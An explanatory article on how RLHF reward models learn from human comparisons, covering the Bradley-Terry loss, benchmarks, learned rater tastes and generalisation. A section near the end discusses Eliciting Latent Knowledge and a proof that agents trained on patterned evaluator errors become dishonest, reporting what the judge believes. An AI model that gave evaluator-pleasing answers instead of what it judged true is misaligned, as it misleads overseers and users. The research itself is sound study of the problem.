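# How reward models learn what human raters prefer, including arbitrary tastes

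## What a reward model is trained to predict

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the response's score. Developers of AI assistants train it on human comparisons. A person, called a rater, sees two responses to the same prompt and picks one, and training adjusts the network until it gives the picked response the higher score. If it does this reliably on pairs it wasn't trained on, it can stand in for the rater. A developer can then score millions of responses that no human will read and use the scores to train the language model that writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known through OpenAI's ChatGPT.

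Developers turned to ratings because many of the things they want from a response are hard to define. Nobody has written a program that checks whether an explanation is clear or a refusal is polite, the way a program can check a sum. Ratings are also practical because, as Nathan Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course, Lambert gives two one-sentence answers to the question of why the sky is blue, and a rater can pick the better one even if they could not have written it. The better answer explains that air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones, while the other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it is basically physics.

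### From prompts to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) is the usual reference for the full procedure. It describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a model that came before ChatGPT. OpenAI collected prompts, most of them typed by customers into an earlier version of the model, and hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. The contractors first wrote example answers. OpenAI then trained its language model GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with such answers, so that it would answer a request instead of continuing the text.

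OpenAI next collected comparisons on about 33,000 prompts. A language model picks each word at random, using probabilities it computes, so the same prompt can yield a different response each time. OpenAI sampled several responses to each prompt and showed a rater four to nine of them to rank. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking produced 6 to 36 preference pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. Pairs from the same ranking have many responses in common. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into a single pool, the reward model overfitted after one pass through the data. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together.

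OpenAI then used the reward model to train the policy, the model that writes the responses. The policy answered prompts from a third set of about 31,000, the reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusted the policy towards answers that scored well. No raters took part at this stage. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because a policy optimised too strongly for the score learns to raise it in ways that raters would not endorse.

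Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have aligned the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own raters and researchers.

### The network

Developers build a reward model from a language model, which reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). For each token, the language model computes a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, that encodes the text up to that point. Its output layer converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one that multiplies each number in the hidden state by a weight and adds up the results. They apply the new layer at the last token, where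 the network has processed the prompt and the whole response, and the resulting sum is the score.

The new layer is tiny, and nearly everything the reward model can detect in a response comes from the language model underneath. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models from several starting models on the same preference pairs. The starting model mattered far more than the pairs on mathematics, where reward models built on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters beat ones built on Llama models ten times the size. A reward model doesn't need to be the same size as the policy. OpenAI used one with 6 billion parameters throughout, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

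### The Bradley-Terry model and the loss

To train on comparisons, developers need a rule that connects two scores to one choice. Nearly all of them use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength p, and sets the chance that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so Lambert and others write the strength as e^r, where r is the score. The formula then becomes

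P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. If the two scores are equal, the model predicts a 50% chance that the rater picks A. If A scores 1 point higher, the chance is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%.

Training minimises a loss, which measures how badly the model predicted the rater's choice. For each preference pair, the loss is −log P(chosen over rejected). Its slope with respect to the score difference has size 1 minus the predicted probability, and this sets how strongly the pair pushes the two scores apart.

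| Chosen score minus rejected score | Predicted chance of the rater's choice | Loss | Push on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 | 0.95 |

A pair that the model already predicts well barely changes it, while a confident mistake changes it about twenty times as much. Suppose raters compare a hundred pairs of the same kind and choose the first sort of response 73 times. At a score gap of 1, each of those 73 pairs pushes the gap wider with a force of 0.27, and each of the other 27 pushes it narrower with a force of 0.73. These pushes cancel, so the gap settles there. The trained gap is therefore the log odds of the rater's choice.

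So the size of a gap reflects how consistently raters choose one response, not how much better that response is. A small difference that every rater notices and likes can produce a wider gap than a serious one that raters disagree about. Some developers also ask raters how strongly they prefer a response. Raters for the early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale, but Lambert notes that training reduced their answers to chosen or rejected. Meta added a term for preference strength when it trained Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

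The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. Adding 10 to every score changes no prediction, and neither does adding a different constant for each prompt, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for tax advice therefore does not make the poem the better response. Zero also has no meaning until someone assigns it one, as OpenAI did by shifting its scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for training a language model, ran a reward model over a public set of preference pairs with unusually long responses and found high positive scores for both the chosen and the rejected responses. The label "chosen" is also relative, because the rater picks one response even when both are wrong.

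The data record which response a person picked, and the loss falls when the network predicts that pick, whether or not the response was better. If raters pick accurate answers because they are accurate, the network has to detect accuracy to predict their choices. If they also prefer long answers, flattering ones, or a certain kind of metaphor, detecting those features also lowers the loss. A rater's choice is often good evidence of quality, but the central question about reward models is how much of a learned score reflects quality and how much reflects whatever else made the raters predictable.

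### Accuracy, and what benchmarks measure

The basic test of a reward model is its accuracy on preference pairs held out of training, meaning the share of pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. Ouyang and colleagues split their raters into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the raters they had trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the unseen group 69.6% of the time. The training raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the models matched a rater about as often as another rater would. A model could score higher than that by always predicting the majority view, which matches an individual rater more often than a second individual does.

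Comparing reward models from different developers requires a shared set of test items. *RewardBench* (2024) introduced the first widely used set, which covers chat, reasoning and safety and pairs each prompt with one chosen and one rejected response. Malik and colleagues built a harder successor from 1,865 prompts, most of them real user requests. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one right response above three wrong ones, so guessing earns 25%. Leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original. The best model in the 2025 results averaged 84.1%, but scored only 66.3% on following precise instructions, such as avoiding a particular letter.

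*RewardBench 2* measures whether a reward model scores correct responses above incorrect ones, not how well it predicts raters' preferences. To avoid the subjectivity of preferences, it uses a program to check whether responses follow precise instructions, majority voting and then a manual check for mathematics, and agreement between two AI judges for factual accuracy. A reward model could therefore predict its raters perfectly and still score badly if the raters were often wrong. One part of the benchmark is directly relevant to arbitrary tastes because it contains questions with many equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one without strongly preferring, for example, red to green.

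Benchmark scores also predict a reward model's usefulness better for some uses than for others. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The simplest use of a reward model is to have a policy write several responses and keep the one that scores highest. Across 113 reward models choosing among 16 responses, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark score and the quality of the result. The link was much weaker when the reward models were used to train a policy. Those that scored from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality, and some of the top scorers helped little because they came from a different model family than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among the best models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse policies after training.

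### Human preference data in 2026

RLHF once dominated the later stages of language model training, but developers increasingly use programs to check answers where they can, as in mathematics and much of coding, and reward the policy for passing the check. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to such training, recommends making tasks checkable wherever possible, because a program gives the same score every time, costs almost nothing to run, and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit. It leaves open-ended helpfulness to learned reward models. Some developers use no reward model at all. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which every prompt had an automatic check, which avoided the noise of a reward model.

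For tasks without a checkable answer, alternatives to the single-score network now include using an existing language model as a judge, or giving an AI judge a rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria it applies one at a time. Choosing the criteria is difficult. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested general rubrics written by people on pairs of research reports and found that they predicted which report humans preferred little better than chance. Rubrics written for each question by a model trained on human preferences did substantially better.

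A third alternative is the generative reward model, a language model that writes out the strengths and weaknesses of each response before scoring it. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), both from the chipmaker NVIDIA, use one trained largely on human comparisons, including votes from Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of anonymous models. Which kind of reward model works better seems to depend on size. In the tests of *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), single-score models did better at 7 to 8 billion parameters but improved little when scaled to 70 billion, while generative models improved a great deal between 7 and 32 billion. The final training stage of *Rufus-Air* still uses a single-score model, with 8 billion parameters.

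Human choices thus still enter the training of many models, sometimes indirectly. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, at least outside the leading companies. Companies also pay for human comparisons to evaluate their models. Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, roughly eight months after it began selling such comparisons.

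## Why an arbitrary taste is as learnable as a good reason

A reward model can learn a rater's liking for sea imagery the same way it learns their liking for correct answers, because the loss has no term for the rater's reason.

Whether a reward model learns a taste depends on three conditions, none of which requires the taste to be sensible. First, the taste has to push the rater's choices in the same direction across many pairs. Second, the base model has to represent the relevant feature already, because each choice carries very little information, and a few thousand choices are better suited to weighting concepts than to teaching new ones. Third, the feature has to vary within the rated pairs, since a choice between two poems about the sea cannot show whether the rater likes poems about the sea.

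### How training sets the weight of a feature

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as accuracy and sea imagery:

r = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Each f is the amount of one feature in the response, and each w is the weight of that feature. The final layer of a reward model computes a sum like this, though it adds up the numbers in the hidden state and not features with names. After each preference pair, training changes the weight of feature k by

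change in wₖ = step size × (1 − P) × (fₖ(chosen) − fₖ(rejected))

where P is the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. The factor 1 − P is the push described in the previous section, and it is the same for every feature. Only the last factor differs between features, and it records how much more of the feature the chosen response had. If someone swapped the labels "accuracy" and "sea imagery", the arithmetic would stay the same. Training also adjusts the layers below the final one, but each parameter there moves by 1 − P times its own effect on the score gap, so the rater's reason does not enter there either.

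A reward model can even give a whim more weight than a good reason, because good reasons are often hard to apply. A rater who always wants the accurate response, but can identify it in only 40% of pairs and guesses in the rest, will pick it 70% of the time, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.85. If the same rater notices sea imagery at a glance and picks the response that has it in 80% of otherwise equal pairs, sea imagery gets a weight of 1.39.

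### Learning a taste for sea imagery

A hypothetical rater gives accuracy a weight of 1.0 and sea imagery a weight of 0.5, and chooses between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The table shows how often the rater picks the first response in four kinds of pair.

| First response | Second response | Score gap | First response wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea imagery | No sea imagery, equally accurate | 0.5 | 62% |
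| Accurate | Inaccurate, same imagery | 1.0 | 73% |
| Accurate, sea imagery | Inaccurate, no sea imagery | 1.5 | 82% |
| Accurate, no sea imagery | Inaccurate, sea imagery | 0.5 | 62% |

In the last kind of pair, the inaccurate response wins 38% of the time because of its imagery.

A reward model has to recover the weight of 0.5 from such choices. Each pair that differs only in sea imagery contributes information equal to P(1 − P), which here is 0.62 × 0.38, or about 0.235. The standard error of the estimated weight after n pairs is 1 / √(0.235n). With 100 pairs it is about 0.21, so the estimate will usually fall between 0.1 and 0.9, which is enough to show that the taste exists but not how strong it is. With 1,000 pairs the standard error falls to about 0.065, and the usual range narrows to between 0.37 and 0.63. The weight on accuracy is no easier to estimate. A hundred pairs that differ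 only in accuracy give it a standard error of about 0.23, slightly worse than for sea imagery, because choices that are closer to certain carry less information.

A taste is harder to learn when it rarely separates the two responses or when few raters share it. A pair in which both responses mention the sea, or neither does, contributes nothing to the estimate. If sea imagery separates the responses in 1% of a dataset of 30,000 pairs, only 300 pairs are informative, and the standard error is about 0.12. If one rater in five has the taste and the others are indifferent, the response with sea imagery wins about 52% of the time across all raters. The weight then drops to about 0.1, and telling it from zero takes roughly 1,600 informative pairs.

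Sea imagery also has to vary separately from accuracy. If every accurate response in the data mentioned the sea and no inaccurate one did, any two weights on these features that add up to 1.5 would predict the choices equally well. The data could not show which feature the rater cared about. This is one way reward models come to favour features that raters did not choose for.

### What the base model has to supply

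The calculation above assumes that the network already has a number that tracks sea imagery. In a real network, training has to find such a number among the thousands in the hidden state, and how many comparisons this takes depends on how clearly the base model represents sea imagery.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, tested how well a base model's existing representations can predict preferences. They left the base model unchanged and took the hidden state from one of its middle layers. With a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into a small number of active features, they looked for features that appeared more often in chosen responses than in rejected ones, or the reverse. They kept 128 of each kind and trained a small network to turn those 256 numbers into a score. With about 1,000 labelled examples per task, this reward model beat every alternative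 they tried at recognising truthful answers, and most of them on two safety datasets. The alternatives used the same labels but also adjusted the language model, and trained over a hundred times as many parameters. The base model therefore held most of the information needed to predict these preferences before any rater's choices were used. Truthfulness and safety are not arbitrary tastes, but the base model probably also has features for the subject of an arbitrary taste, such as the sea, because its training data covered a large part of the internet.

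Preference training may fail to improve a weak base model, as an early experiment shows. *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the writer Gwern Branwen's attempt, between November 2019 and January 2020, to teach his own taste in music to a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on folk tunes written as text. He compared 7,429 pairs of tunes, listening to about ten seconds of each tune and picking the better one, which took more than 40 hours. He trained a reward model on his choices and then trained a policy against it, repeating the cycle about 23 times. In a final blind test, he preferred the trained policy's tunes to the original model's in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, which is not clearly different from chance.

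The reward model apparently could not recognise even plain repetition as bad. Policies kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one note or phrase, and even after these were labelled as losers, the next policy produced similar ones. Branwen thought the reward model had not learned his taste adequately, and suspected he had too few ratings, since OpenAI had used up to 60,000 for some text tasks. He also blamed his choice of pairs. OpenAI's pairs had often shared a long opening and then diverged, while his were unrelated tunes that differed in almost everything. The formula for the standard error supports this explanation. If other differences between two tunes already produce a score gap of 3, P(1 − P) falls to 0.045, and the pair provides about a fifth as much information about a subtle feature as a closely matched pair would.

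After OpenAI reported much better results with larger models in 2020, Branwen attributed his failure to low sample efficiency, meaning that his model learned too little from each example. A larger model starts with better representations and needs fewer comparisons to connect them to a taste. He doubted that poor labels were the cause, since nobody was better placed to judge what he liked. His experiment can't settle the question, because the reinforcement learning was also unstable and a script had labeled about 70% of the pairs in the final data. The script marked broken tunes as losers, which may have taught the reward model to detect faulty notation instead of dull music. But his explanation fits later evidence, including Malik and colleagues' finding that the starting model can matter far more than the preference pairs.

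### Tastes in real preference data

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find raters' tastes in rating datasets without guessing them in advance, and applied it to seven widely used datasets. They removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their results mostly concern style, content and values.

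The researchers started with text embeddings, lists of numbers that summarise what a text is about. For each pair of responses, they subtracted one embedding from the other, then trained a sparse autoencoder to rebuild these differences from 32 features, with about four active in a typical pair. Each feature captures one way the paired responses tend to differ. A language model read five pairs in which a feature was strong and described the difference in a short phrase, such as "uses emojis". To check the phrase, another language model applied it to 300 other pairs, and the researchers discarded any phrase that did not match the feature's values.

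Up to this point the method doesn't use the raters' choices. It finds what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the features that vary enough within pairs for the data to reveal a preference about them. To find expressed preferences, the ones raters showed, they fitted a logistic regression that predicts the choice from each feature, controlling for the difference in length. This is the same calculation as in the sea-imagery example, but with features found in the data instead of invented ones.

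A small number of readable features predicted a large share of the choices. Movva and colleagues measured prediction with a statistic called AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. A reward model with 3 billion parameters averaged 0.766, and the readable features averaged 0.672. The features recovered 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, and 84% of the improvement available from the full embeddings. They recovered 93% of the reward model's improvement on Arena but only 30% on HH-RLHF, a set of comparisons that Anthropic collected for an early assistant. Even the full embeddings recovered only about half of the reward model's improvement on HH-RLHF, so the low figure partly reflects what the embeddings leave out.

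Such a regression finds correlations, so a feature may predict raters' choices without having caused them. Movva and colleagues point out that a reward model will learn the feature either way. They did find some evidence that the features match what raters had in mind. In the Community Alignment dataset, some raters explained why they chose a response. A language model judged that at least one of the pair's active features matched the explanation in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random from the inactive ones.

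Community Alignment also shows that what a reward model can learn from a dataset depends heavily on the responses raters choose between. Its raters were told to start conversations about values, as were the raters for another dataset, PRISM. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment had one model write four responses that expressed diverse values, and these differed in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. A reward model trained only on PRISM would have little chance to learn a preference for budget travel, even if the raters held it strongly.

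Raters in different datasets also had opposite tastes. In the Reddit dataset, the chosen comment is the one that received far more upvotes. A flippant joke in place of advice made a response more likely to win on Reddit and Arena, but HH-RLHF raters penalised such jokes. Of the features Movva and colleagues compared across datasets, PRISM raters penalised an informal tone the most, although Arena users strongly preferred one. The effect of jokes on Reddit was small. A witty one-liner raised a comment's chance of winning by about 3 percentage points, slang raised it by 7, and a curt, dismissive quip lowered it by 3. But a reward model trained on Reddit votes would still learn the opposite preference about the same joke from one trained on HH-RLHF, and nothing in either dataset shows that the preference is particular to its raters.

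Some of the larger effects are harder to dismiss as matters of style. On Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 points. In the clearest cases, users had voted for unsafe content over a proper refusal, and Movva and colleagues also used this pattern to relabel the data. HH-RLHF raters had the opposite preference, and going along with violent or illegal requests lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. A developer would consider the first preference a fault and the second a reason for collecting the data, but the two are equally regular patterns in their respective datasets.

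A clear pattern in raters' choices doesn't always show why they made them. In Community Alignment, a response lost 34 points for mentioning environmental sustainability. Movva and colleagues looked at the pairs and found that sustainability was usually beside the point. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing response recommended renting or buying second-hand. The raters seem to have been rejecting irrelevant content, which is a good reason. They were probably not hostile to the environment, since 75% of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model could fit the same choices by learning to penalise any mention of sustainability, even where it is relevant.

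Raters also differed within a dataset. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lost a response 48 points on average, but Movva and colleagues estimated that 18% of the raters preferred paragraphs. Letting this one feature's weight vary by rater improved predictions slightly, by up to 1.1% after 16 conversations per rater. An individual's taste in formatting is therefore regular enough to learn from very little data, if the developer knows who made each choice.

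### Choices do not separate values from mistakes

A developer usually wants a reward model to learn what raters value, not their mistakes. If raters choose the option with sea imagery in 62% of otherwise equal pairs, they may enjoy the imagery, or it may distract them from what they care about. Collecting more choices of the same kind would make the 62% estimate more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

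*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. It divides a person into a reward function, which describes what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and errors. An observer tries to work out both parts from the person's behaviour. The paper makes this task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation.

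Their first theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour is enough to prove this. It is compatible with every reward function, so behaviour alone rules none of them out. Acting on a guess isn't safe either, because whatever an assistant does on the person's behalf, some reward function that fits the evidence makes the result at least half as bad as the worst possible outcome.

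Results like this usually disappear once the observer prefers simpler explanations, a rule known as Occam's razor. The second part of the paper argues that this one does not. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and describe three absurd explanations that are all very short once the behaviour is given. Applied to a rater, they are:

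- The rater wants nothing, and just happens to make these choices.
- The rater wants to make exactly these choices, and succeeds every time.
- The rater wants to avoid exactly these choices, and fails every time.

Any correct explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the rater's behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations are close to this minimum because they add only a line or two. A sensible explanation is much longer because it must also specify which choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for something. A full account of a person's values would have to include how much the number changed what they would pay, and why the effect was larger for chocolate than for wine. Preferring simpler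 explanations therefore favours the absurd ones. It also doesn't rule out the mirror image of a sensible explanation, in which the person wants the opposite of everything and acts against those wants, since reversing both parts takes almost no extra code.

The theorem about behaviour is certain, but the other parts of this argument are less secure. The claim that the absurd explanations are short holds in any ordinary programming language, though someone could design a language in which the true explanation takes a single character. The claim that sensible explanations are much longer is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what counts as a mistake, and that philosophers and economists have long failed to find a simple rule for identifying one. They also considered measures of simplicity that include running time, and found that the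 absurd explanations still score well.

Reward models avoid the problem by using the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that a rater picks the response they value more, with random errors that become rarer as the difference in value grows. Armstrong and Mindermann call this planner noisily rational. The assumption treats every regular tendency as a value and only randomness as error. The 62% for sea imagery therefore becomes a liking of 0.5 by definition, and a bias that the rater would be embarrassed to discover would also count as a liking.

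### Adding assumptions or other evidence

One reply to the theorem is that people work out each other's wants all the time, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and do not come from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a reasonable choice. A developer could also assume, for instance, that a rater who learns that a response is false would no longer want to choose it, or that imagery is no reason to prefer one piece of tax advice to another. Even a few such assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. The theorem is therefore a reason to give up on learning values from choices and a preference for simplicity alone, but not on learning them from people altogether.

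However, a developer can't use the choices to correct a wrong assumption. For example, the assumption of noisy rationality fits many datasets but leads to wrong conclusions about people whose errors are systematic. More detailed assumptions are often disputed by the people they are meant to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study of the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambling, in which participants disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A developer training a reward model could assume without controversy that accuracy matters more than imagery in tax advice, but assuming the same about a poem would mean choosing one taste over another.

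Evidence about how someone reached a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, and Bob can beat it only with one unlikely hand, but he is betting as though he has it. Alice calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These opposite motives lead to the same action. But if Alice were a computer program, we could check its code to see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it called because it expected to win or to lose.

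This works only if the parts of the program mean what they seem to mean. A variable called "chance of winning" might hold something else, and a human brain has no labelled variables. It is more practical to ask raters for their reasons, as Community Alignment did. A rater who writes that a response about sustainability ignored the question tells us something that the choice alone did not. But an explanation is also a piece of behaviour, and using it requires assuming that people report their reasons accurately, which they often don't. Armstrong and Mindermann note that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values.

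An answer key gives a developer a firmer basis for identifying raters' mistakes. If the key shows that raters regularly chose false answers, and the developer assumes that raters want true ones, the developer can identify those choices as mistakes. This works only for accuracy, and only where a key exists, so it can't help determine whether a taste in imagery is a mistake.

### Predicting the judge or reporting the truth

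A related problem arises when raters are wrong about the facts and the model could be right. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each plan it considers, and people judge from the predicted video whether the diamond is safe. Some plans would tamper with the camera so that the video still shows the diamond after it is gone. To predict that video correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out that the camera will be tampered with. The developers therefore train an extra part of the network, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, but they can train it only on cases that people understand well enough to label.

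Two different reporters would do well in this training. The direct translator puts what the AI has inferred about the vault into human terms. The human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two give identical answers and have the same loss when people judge correctly, but when a person makes a mistake, the human simulator reproduces it and gets the lower loss. After training, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe whenever the tampering is good enough to fool people.

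A reward model fits ordinary preference data better by predicting what raters will choose than by predicting which response is true. Suppose that in 95 of 100 pairs, raters choose the true response, which is also the more convincing one. In the other five, they choose a convincing falsehood. A score based on how convincing a response is predicts all 100 choices, while a score based on truth gets those five wrong. Training changes the model most when it is confidently wrong, so those five pairs shift weight from truth to whatever makes a response convincing. The model can still give accuracy a large weight where raters can check it.

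Simplicity may not favour the honest answer, though one might hope it would, as with values and mistakes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which reviewed proposed solutions to the vault problem, describe cases where simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating everything the AI has worked out. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, on the theory that an honest reporter draws on more information. The human simulator could get around this by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible.

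Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved theorems about the problem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They consider an agent that answers questions and receives a reward when an evaluator judges the answer correct, and define an honest answer as the one the agent itself considers most probable. If the evaluator makes mistakes in a learnable pattern during training, every agent that earns the highest possible reward in all circumstances is dishonest, because it gives the answers the evaluator believes. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some later, the same training may produce either an honest agent or one that simulates the evaluator. In their example, a model labels computer code as correct or incorrect. Flawless labels on easy code fit both a model that detects errors and a model that predicts what a human engineer would say. The two differ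 only on code with errors too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The first result is closer to the situation of most reward models, since raters make mistakes and many of them follow a pattern. However, it describes an ideal agent, and a real network may not reproduce all of its raters' errors, especially rare ones. Errors that follow no pattern cannot be learned and only narrow the score gaps. The second result shows that training could go wrong but gives no estimate of how often. Both results concern training that selects a model by its answers alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest that developers might instead base some of the feedback on what happens inside the model, which would require distinguishing the model's own estimate of what is true from its estimate of what a rater will believe.

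## How a reward model scores responses and people outside its data

A trained reward model can score any text, even if no one has rated anything like it. Developers depend on this because a policy writes new responses throughout its training, and raters have seen almost none of them. Some answer the kinds of prompt the raters worked on. Others concern subjects the data did not cover, go to users who would have chosen differently from the raters, or are unlike any response the raters compared. The score is more reliable in some of these cases than in others.

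### How one choice changes other scores

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, worked out what happens to the score of an unrated response when a reward model trains on one preference pair. They assumed that training changes only the final layer and leaves the hidden states as the base model computes them. The score of the new response then changes by

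step size × (1 − P) × (h(new) · h(chosen) − h(new) · h(rejected))

where P is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice and h is the hidden state of each response. The dot means multiplying two hidden states number by number and adding up the products. The result is large when both have high values in the same places, so it works as a measure of similarity. The new response gains if it is more similar to the chosen response than to the rejected one.

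Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, one for sea imagery and one for formality. A rater picks a poem at (1, 0.2) over a poem at (0, 0.4). A new poem about the tide, at (0.9, 0.8), has a similarity of 1.06 to the chosen poem and 0.32 to the rejected one, so its score rises. A formal poem about mountains, at (0, 0.8), has similarities of 0.16 and 0.32, so its score falls a little. It falls because the chosen poem happened to be less formal than the rejected one, even though the rater may have no opinion about formality.

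Under the same assumption, and with the simplest training algorithm, these changes add up, so the final score of an unrated response is its starting score plus one such change for every training step on every rated pair. The raters determine which response in each pair counts as chosen, and the base model determines how similar the unrated response is to each response in the pair. Developers usually train the lower layers too, which adds terms that are harder to interpret. Razin and colleagues trained all the layers in their experiments, and the results still matched the formula's predictions.

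A single score also lets a reward model predict choices between responses that nobody has compared with each other. If raters choose A over B and B over C, the scores imply that they would choose A over C. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes how much this helps in a simple case where raters' preferences follow a single score. A model that estimates every pair separately learns about each pair only from ratings of that pair, while a score for A draws on every comparison that includes A. With K responses and the same number of ratings, the pair-by-pair model's error bound is larger by a factor on the order of √K, or roughly ten for a hundred responses. But no set of scores can fit raters who choose A over B, B over C and C over A.

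### New responses to familiar prompts

Reward models are most reliable when the prompt is familiar and only the wording of the response is new. Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that state an opinion and ask whether the model agrees. They wrote four chosen replies that agreed and four rejected replies that disagreed, trained reward models on them, and tested the models on paraphrases. The models ranked every paraphrased pair correctly.

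The researchers also trained implicit reward models with the same data and language model. These calculate the score from the probabilities that the language model gives to the words of the response. They ranked only about 2% of the paraphrased pairs correctly. Their version of the formula depends on whether the exact tokens match, so raising the score of one reply can lower the score of another that means the same thing. An ordinary reward model can handle new wording because its hidden state represents meaning as well as words.

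Razin and colleagues trained ordinary reward models on UltraFeedback, a large set of realistic chat responses labelled by an AI model. The models were less accurate on test responses that had been paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish.

A reward model also has to detect small differences between responses. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this before the InstructGPT project, using reward models trained on about 65,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. They asked raters to improve existing summaries with as few changes as possible. Other raters, who did not know which version had been edited, preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored it higher 82.8% of the time.

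Some of these edits changed a single word. When a rater corrected a summary from "I don't like her" to "I still like her", the score rose by 0.64, which corresponds to a 65% chance that a rater would choose the corrected version. Another summary described a friend smashing the writer's phone and ended with the loss of "a good friend". A rater changed "friend" to "phone", but the score fell by 0.64.

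### New subjects

Stiennon and colleagues also applied their reward model to summaries of news articles without training it on any. It agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters agreed with each other (66.9%). On summaries of Reddit posts, it agreed with raters about 70% of the time. Raters also scored the policy's news summaries almost as highly as those from a model of the same size trained on news summaries. Raters look for much the same things in both kinds of summary, such as accurate coverage of the main points, so a reward model that detects these features in one can use them to score the other.

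However, always choosing the longer summary would have agreed with raters 62.4% of the time on news, compared with 54% to 57% on Reddit. The reward model itself chose the longer summary in 64.7% of the news pairs. Part of its success may therefore have come from scoring longer summaries higher, which happened to suit the news data. Favoring length could still be reasonable, since a longer summary has room for more of the article, but the agreement figures can't show whether the model was detecting coverage or only length.

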